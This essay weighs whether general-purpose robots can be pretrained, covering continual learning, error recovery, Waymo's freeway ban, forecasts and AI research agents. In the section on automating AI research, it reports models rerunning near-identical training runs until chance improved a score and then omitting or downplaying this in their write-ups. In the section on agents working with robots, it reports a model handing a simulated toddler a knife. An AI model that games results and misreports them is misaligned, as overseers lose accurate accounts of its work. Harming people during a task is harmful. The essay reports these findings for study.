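Some roboticists think no amount of training before deployment will produce a general-purpose robot. Jun Jin, writing as jimchris, in *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, made the argument in a talk in May 2026. It has four steps:

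1. Small changes in the world can require very different movements. A new drawer handle may need another grasp, for example.
2. These changes never stop, because tools wear out, people move things and their preferences change.
3. The world is so much larger than any robot that the robot can't store the right action for every situation. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call this the Big World Hypothesis.
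4. A general-purpose robot therefore has to keep learning from its own experience after deployment.

Jin accepts that reinforcement learning can fill gaps left by pretraining on a particular task, but doubts that it can cover endless change. Somebody has to define success for every task, and failed attempts on a real robot can break things. Many methods also assume that the robot will be told when a new task begins, but a robot in a home gets no signal when a handle becomes slippery.

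The third step is true, but the fourth doesn't follow from it. A robot needn't store every situation if it has learned rules that cover many of them. π0.7, for example, folded shirts with arms it had never used for laundry. GEN-1.5, which appeared three months after the talk, also makes pretraining and experience harder to separate, because it learned new tasks after pretraining by using an ability it had gained during pretraining.

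Jin concludes that general ability can't be "fully specified offline, once and for all", which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. GEN-1.5 is consistent with this, because it loses what it learned from a demonstration once that demonstration leaves its 30-second window. A robot that learned to use the coffee machine this way would need a new demonstration every morning, unless it saved the first one and could retrieve it when needed.

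Jin proposes a test that would compare robots over a long period of changing conditions, without telling them when a task begins or ends. At each moment, the tester would estimate how much better the best available alternative, such as a specialized policy or a human correction, would have done. If a robot learns from experience, that gap should shrink. Jin knows of no benchmark that works this way, so no one has yet measured whether experience succeeds where pretraining falls short. If it does, faster chips won't shorten the time robots need to spend working, although a company could pool the experience of thousands of robots.

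### Learning without forgetting

A neural network keeps all its skills in the same settings, so learning a new task can damage an old one. Let L_old and L_new be the errors on the two tasks. A training step on the new task moves the settings by −η∇L_new, where η is a small step size and ∇ marks the direction in which an error rises fastest. The error on the old task then changes by approximately

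ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new.

If the two directions are similar, the product is positive and performance on the old task also improves. If they conflict, performance on the old task gets worse, and recordings of the new task don't show this decline.

Taking fewer steps limits the damage, so GEN-1.5's ten steps are promising. But Generalist adapted the pretrained model to each task separately, so its results don't show whether one copy could learn all ten tasks in turn and still do the first.

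The straightforward remedy is to keep the old recordings and train on everything again, which can work well. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on data recorded from earlier specialist policies, and the single model matched them at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

Repeated training takes a lot of compute. Suppose each of 1,000 tasks adds one unit of training, and a company retrains its model on everything after each new task. The total is 1 + 2 + ... + 1,000 = 500,500 units, compared with 1,000 if it trained once at the end. If it retrains after every 100 tasks, the total is 5,500. A company with a large data centre can therefore overcome much of the problem by using more compute. But the robot still has to wait for the next update to retain what it learned this morning, and engineers have to check after each update that the old skills still work.

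*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) calls this recurring burden the "retraining tax" and proposes to avoid it by leaving the network unchanged. In this system, GPT-6 Astra divides a few demonstrations into stages and turns each stage into a "skill block". A block for picking up a can, for example, contains the goal, the conditions for using the block, a strategy, and a test of whether the gripper is still holding the can. The robot recalculates positions and paths in every scene and checks each stage before starting the next. Blocks that pass their tests enter a permanent library, and a separate memory records failures and repairs.

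Nie and colleagues also propose a way to measure how fast a deployed robot gains skills. They would record how much of a teacher's time each new task takes before the robot reaches a fixed success rate. They expect this time, D, to fall according to

D(X) = D_∞ + B X^(−β),

where X is the amount of past experience that the robot can still use, D_∞ is the teaching time that will always remain, and B and β are positive constants. The formula has the same shape as the scaling laws for robot data, with useful experience in place of recordings. They expect errors on related future tasks to fall in the same way.

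This is a good measure of generality, because a robot whose hundredth task takes as long to teach as its first has gained little from the previous 99. So far the formula is only a hypothesis. In a pilot on two simulated tasks, a robot with six blocks in its library failed all six attempts, and with two more taught blocks it succeeded in four of six. That shows a stored skill can be useful later, but not that teaching time follows a power law. The system also succeeded 99.9% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks, and 92.4% when the researchers varied conditions such as lighting, layout and camera position.

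Leaving the network unchanged prevents forgetting, but as the library grows, the robot has to find the right block among many and fit it to the scene. Written strategies also depend on tools that can already make the movements. If none of them can guide a plug into its socket by touch, describing the task won't supply that skill, and somebody will have to train or build a controller for it.

Researchers also haven't solved how a robot should decide which memories and skills to keep. Jin suggests keeping one only if its expected benefit outweighs the resources needed to store and use it. That is sensible, but the benefit depends on future tasks that neither the robot nor its makers can foresee.

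### Fifty steps and the value of a second attempt

A robot that remembers how to do a job can still fail if one mistake ruins the job. Suppose a job has 50 steps and every one has to succeed. If the robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it completes the job 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it completes the job about 95% of the time. Improving each step by less than one percentage point therefore cuts failed jobs from 39% to 5%. Even then, a robot that did 20 such jobs a day would fail at about one a day on average.

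Recovery from mistakes changes the calculation. Let p be the chance that an attempt at a step succeeds, and r the share of failures that the robot notices and can undo. After such a failure, the robot is back where it started and can try again. Its chance s of eventually completing the step is then

s = p + (1 − p) × r × s, which gives s = p/(1 − r(1 − p)).

| Success per attempt | 50-step job, no recovery | 50-step job, recovery from 90% of failures |
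|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 58% |
| 99% | 61% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99.5% |

A robot that recovers from nine in ten of its mistakes is about as useful as one that makes a tenth as many. Recovery may also be easier, because the robot doesn't have to get everything right the first time. GEN-1 showed some of this ability when it sorted car parts into kits. If a washer slipped out of position in the gripper, the robot would put it down and pick it up again, or adjust it with the other hand.

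The formula is optimistic in assuming that each new attempt has the same chance of success. A robot that misjudges the position of a glass lid will probably misjudge it again, as GPT-6 Astra repeated its mistake with the tube when it had no touch readings. More compute might help a robot notice such failures and choose a different approach. But it can't restore a broken glass, so the important measure for long jobs is how often the robot makes a mistake that it can't undo or doesn't notice.

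### Waymo and the construction zone

Rare events are the hardest to prepare for, because robots have few examples to learn from and may not get a second attempt. Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, but on 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but kept offering rides on city streets. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

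In its own analysis of those 270 million miles, which ran through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). This is consistent with the regulator's decision, because a crash rate averages mostly ordinary miles, while the regulator was concerned about what could happen when a car drives among road workers.

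A calculation shows why so much experience may not be enough. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange situation on the road, and each occurs once in a billion miles. A fleet will meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average. Yet after 270 million miles, it will have met only about 24% of the kinds (1 − e^(−0.27)). The fleet will therefore meet strange situations often, and most of them will be new to it.

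Construction zones are not that rare, however, and Waymo had already had trouble with them. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the incidents continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar events on 18 May. Waymo had also recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). One likely reason the incidents continued is that every construction zone has a different arrangement of cones, barriers and vehicles, so a correction for one may not work at the next.

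The best argument that scale could help with rare events is that general knowledge can replace direct experience. A person who has never seen a police roadblock on a freeway still knows not to drive around it. Large language models have learned a great deal about such situations from text, and a car or robot that could apply this knowledge would need fewer examples. But it would first have to recognize the situation from its cameras and then react within a second or so, which is harder than answering a question about it.

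Waymo could stop driving on freeways and still have a business in the cities, but a household robot maker can't easily limit its robots to homes where nothing unexpected happens.

### Robots at work in late 2026

Companies that already use humanoids mostly avoid the need for adaptation by giving them one job in a fixed place. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, handles parts for bearings at a factory in South Carolina, and Toyota began using seven Digits in Canada in April, according to the trade site IIoT World. The same site reports that a robot from the Chinese company AGIBOT works on an electronics production line with a 99.9% success rate. A 50-step job would require that level of reliability, but the products and surroundings on this line vary little.

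According to Newsroom America's summary, the October article in *MIT Technology Review* found that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. This is now too strong as a description of laboratory results, because π0.7 and GEN-1.5 both had some success with tasks or robots that their developers hadn't prepared them for. It is closer to the truth for robots that people can buy. Neo, for example, costs $20,000 and still depends on its remote operator for most tasks. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* lists untangling cables and chopping vegetables among the simple jobs that robots struggle with.

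The people who build these machines disagree about the remedy. Jonathan Hurst of Agility rejects the idea that more training data is the answer and expects useful home robots to take another ten years. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January that humanoids would match human ability in 2026, but the robots now at work fall far short of that. Agility has a commercial reason to favour warehouses and factories over homes, and NVIDIA has one to encourage robot makers to buy chips.

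Agility's quarterly reports may provide better evidence. The company listed its shares in November, and Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, expects the reports to cover demand, safety problems, new uses and how the robots compare with human workers. Agility has already disclosed that the robots' relatively high cost is an obstacle, and better adaptation wouldn't remove it.

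## Whether AI that does research could solve what remains

Engineers expect research to deliver most of what robots still lack, such as hands that last and policies that adapt. AI now does a growing share of research, so compute might help robots by a longer route. Instead of training a robot policy with a thousand times the compute, a company could spend the compute on AI that works out how to build a better robot. This argument, sufficiency through AI research, has three premises:

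1. Growing compute will yield AI that does research as well as people do.
2. What robots lack is mostly better algorithms and designs.
3. Such AI could find them with few physical experiments.

If all three hold, compute is enough after all, even if scaling up today's policies and simulating their experience both fall short.

### AI as a researcher

OpenAI tracks how often its agents, AI systems that carry out a job in many steps, finish the research tasks staff assign them. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success varied widely by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs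 and 25% for writing the code that serves models. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over those months, so part of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate.

Other measurements also indicate that AI speeds up research with a clear target. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training script run faster using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as the others made in eight.

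Inventing a method is harder than improving a script. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to devise a new way of training language models. Epoch compared their results with those of a method that people had recently published and the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out. Two newer models had probably seen the published method during their training and still didn't match its results, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too.

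*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes from two case studies that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, but not yet on open-ended questions.

The first premise is therefore not true yet, though the trend is steep and newer models have already replaced both of the ones that Epoch AI tested without the answer. The idea that compute alone would make it true is the weaker part. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that very rapid progress is possible, but concedes that limits on good data are already reducing the gains from larger training runs. To automate AI research, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice exercises for most parts of the job. AI that does research might thus need a large stock of recordings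 of people at work, as robots do.

### Missing programs and missing hands

One way to test the second premise is to have a person steer a robot through a chore. If the person succeeds, the robot's body is good enough for that chore and only the right program is missing. A reader makes this argument in a comment on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*. The reader adds that people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, so an AI that couldn't do at least as well would hardly count as superintelligent.

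The test supports the premise for much housework. Physical Intelligence's operators could fold T-shirts with industrial arms they had never used for the task, and Neo does chores in homes under remote control. But the test also shows where robots' bodies fall short, because no operator can fit a wide gripper inside a sleeve or lift a heavy pot with a weak hand.

Many robot hands are weak, according to Inference Magazine. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which its maker describes as the most advanced five-fingered robot hand in the world, can carry 4. One recent robot hand has 17 touch sensors and another has 94, both a tiny fraction of the number in a human hand.

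Some of the replacements depend on how new materials behave, and researchers learn that by making the materials. No one could design these parts on paper alone. Inference Magazine describes several such projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency. One group has made a material that conducts more electricity the harder it is pressed, and wants to build it into an artificial skin. Another is stacking layers of liquid droplets that compress when a current flows, to move finger joints, because ordinary electric motors work poorly at very small sizes.

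Inference Magazine is discussing robots that could do every physical task, which is harder than doing most of them. An AI that used existing robot hands as well as possible might reach general robotic intelligence before anyone perfected an artificial muscle. It would probably succeed sooner at tidying than at nursing or general repair, where Anthropic found that today's robots can do little of the work even in highly controlled environments. Poor transfer can't explain those failures, because robots need little transfer in a controlled environment.

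### A learning method that carries over

Forethought argues that future AI could get around the shortage of robot data because it needn't learn the way today's AI does. It distinguishes a trained network from the learning method that produced it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. Engineers developed the Transformer, the network design behind language models, for text, and it now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved for hunting, yet people can learn string theory. So if AI researchers found a method that learned to code from as few examples as a person needs, Forethought would expect it to learn physical work about as efficiently. Developers could search for such a method using digital tasks, which are quick to test, then check it on other digital tasks and a few physical ones.

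The distinction is sound, and robot policies that use Transformers are good evidence for it. But Transformers still need a lot of data when they are used in robots. A new method's ability to learn from few examples would have to carry over to robots, and Forethought's examples don't establish that it would. Chess and Go are both games with exact rules. Human brains evolved to control bodies and later proved good at abstract work, but a method developed on code would have to transfer in the opposite direction. Forethought's best reply is that AI companies, unlike evolution, can measure how well a method transfers to physical tasks and keep adjusting it, which is reasonable, though each measurement requires a robot.

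Nobody has found such a method yet. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match a person's efficiency. It also places hope in artificial training data, a broad search for new kinds of AI, and better in-context learning. GEN-1.5 can already learn some short tasks in context.

Forethought thinks data would arrive quickly if the method existed. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras, giving AI 300 years of experience in four months. At 40 hours a week, that is about 690,000 hours of recording. Figure's Index app received that much every 16 days in its early months, but Figure's robots still often failed in unfamiliar homes. Forethought's plan therefore depends on how much a future method could learn from each hour.

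A head camera also doesn't record force. An apprentice plumber can watch somebody tighten a joint, but has to learn by feel how tight is tight enough. Even a robot that learned as efficiently as the apprentice would need to practice with its own hands. Thousands of robots could share what each one learned, but they would have to be built first.

### The time that experiments take

The argument against this is that progress in robotics has to wait for physical events. As Inference Magazine points out, an AI that improves other AI can test its ideas inside a data centre, while an AI that improves robots has to find out whether a real robot drops fewer plates. Quick checking helps in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer can verify. By the next day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a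 sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. Engineers can't find a fault in a gripper that quickly if it takes a month of use to appear.

A formula known as Amdahl's law shows how much physical work can slow a fast thinker. Let f be the share of each development cycle that goes into building and testing, and suppose AI does the rest s times as fast. The whole cycle then speeds up by a factor of

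1/(f + (1 − f)/s).

If f, the share of each cycle that faster thinking can't shorten, is a quarter, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people would speed up the cycle 3.9 times. Even infinitely fast thinking couldn't raise this above four. Needing fewer prototypes would help more. If the same AI also needed only a tenth as many cycles, it would finish 39 times as fast as people.

The dispute is largely about how many prototypes a very capable designer would need. Inference Magazine accepts that good AI would reduce the number but doubts that it could reach zero, because simulations are an imperfect guide to how materials wear. The time needed to test durability is a separate limit. A hand meant to last five years at eight hours a day has to survive 14,600 hours of use, and testing it around the clock takes 20 months. Testing a hundred hands at once would give more reliable results but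 would still take 20 months. Engineers can apply heavier loads to speed up the wear, but then the hand may break in ways it wouldn't in normal use.

The third premise is therefore more plausible for policies than for robot hands. Software developers can test many policies on the same robots within a day, and a company can buy more robots to test more. A new material or mechanism takes longer to test because somebody has to make it first.

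### Agents that work on robots

Several experiments have tested how much of the work on robots AI can already do. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them roboticists, into two teams and had them program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other team.

Ten months later, in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same tasks without a human team. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. An earlier model, Opus 4.1, had got stuck connecting to the robot when it worked alone. Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress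 to general scaling rather than special effort on robotics, and the argument from compute depends on progress of this kind.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. People using a hand controller had fetched the ball after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it. The jobs that Opus 4.7 did quickly, like connecting to a camera and detecting a ball, were ordinary software work, and none of them involved training a policy to control the robot's joints.

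Agents do better when they can watch the results and revise their program as they go. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), coding agents controlled real robots this way and succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups. Notes saved from earlier attempts made the agents more efficient and helped a weaker model succeed more often. *VICTR* (2026) reports a pilot study in which GPT-6 Astra steered a two-armed robot in steps of one to three seconds. The model planned well, but specialised policies were still better at carrying out the movements.

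These results bear on whether a superintelligent AI could simply pilot robots. Current models are better at the planning this requires than at the perception. In simulations that Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed to expose failures, Claude models almost always behaved well when they read about a situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a robot in the same situation. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a simulated toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

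Agents can also train policies for robots, which is closer to what the argument predicts. In *ENPIRE* (2026), people first help build a set-up with safety limits, a way for the robot to reset the scene, and an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded. Coding agents then run a policy on real robots, study the failures, rewrite the training code and try again. According to *Embodied First Exam* (2026), the resulting policies succeed 99% of the time at delicate tasks such as organising a box of pins. Agents with more robots reached the same performance sooner.

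ENPIRE is the best evidence so far for the third premise, because AI did the experimental work and produced a reliable policy. The experiments were still physical, though, and the loop suits tasks that a robot can undo and repeat, such as putting pins in a box, better than tasks it can't undo, such as cooking an egg. Success is also easier to define for placing pins than for cleaning a kitchen.

Results with other systems are mixed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of such work, describes an agent called RoboCoach that rewrites training code. On four tasks with real robots in two laboratories, its policies succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 51% for reference policies prepared on the same budget. In another test, Claude Code with the older Sonnet 4.6 model wrote simulated practice environments. On three tasks its code ran without error in nine of ten runs, but none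 of those runs produced a successful policy, so working code is evidently a poor sign that a robot will learn from it. ARPG, a system of agents built for this purpose, produced successful policies in nine, four and four of ten runs on the same tasks.

The choice of simulator can matter as much as the agent. In one set of real-robot trials in the same review, policies trained in one simulator succeeded in at most two of ten attempts, while policies trained in three other simulators succeeded in four to nine.

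More compute would help this kind of research directly. Some systems have an agent propose a scoring rule and then train an entire policy to test the rule, which *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) identifies as a major use of compute. With more compute, an agent could try more rules before anyone had to use a robot.

The writer ameliakmichael observes that coding agents haven't yet dramatically accelerated robotics, and thinks this may be a sign that progress requires more real-world data. But ameliakmichael warns against extending today's trends too confidently. A future model might build far more realistic simulations or recover the missing movements from existing video, in which case a scaling law fitted to teleoperation data would underestimate how quickly robots could improve.

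### Forecasts and their assumptions

Forecasts of capable robots differ by decades, partly because forecasters make different assumptions about what drives progress. The earliest is in jacobrintamaki's essay *The One Nine Thesis*, which proposes that by the end of 2026 robots "could be" able to handle objects at human speed, with 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world. At the other extreme, Jonathan Hurst of Agility says robots that do household chores are 20 to 30 years away (Shao, 2026, *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’*).

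| Forecaster | Forecast | What it assumes | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| jacobrintamaki | Human speed and 90% reliability by the end of 2026 | Data, simulation and run-time compute all grow quickly | Yes, and it looks wrong |
| Jonathan Hurst | Household chores in 20 to 30 years | More training data isn't the answer | Not before the 2040s |
| Anthropic | Robots compete with people on cost in 10% of job tasks in 40 years | Robot prices keep falling as they have in the past | Only the trend |
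| Forethought | AI automates most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion | AI finds a learning method as data-efficient as a person | No, because it has no date |

The One Nine forecast has less than a month left, so it can be scored now. In September, Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes. GEN-1 did better, but only on tasks it had trained for, which isn't general-purpose reliability. Because the forecast says only "could be," it isn't necessarily wrong if the outcome doesn't happen.

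One of the essay's assumptions did come true. It suggested that the 900 hours of first-person recordings used by 1X, the maker of Neo, could grow more than a hundredfold during the year. Figure's app was soon receiving that many hours about every two days. Robots still didn't reach 90% reliability in new places, which is mild evidence that a hundredfold increase in data isn't enough.

Hurst's forecast is harder to judge, partly because he has also estimated that useful home robots are ten years away. The two estimates are compatible if a robot can be useful while doing only a few chores. Most past forecasts of household robots, including Moravec's, were too early, which is a reason for caution. But that record comes almost entirely from years when AI did little research, so it can't refute a forecast based on AI taking over the research.

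Anthropic estimated that each year over the past 50 years, robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, halving the quarter of physical tasks that robots still can't do would take about 34 years. If AI that does research is going to transform robotics, the rate should rise well above 2% long before robots can do everything, so tracking it could reveal the change early.
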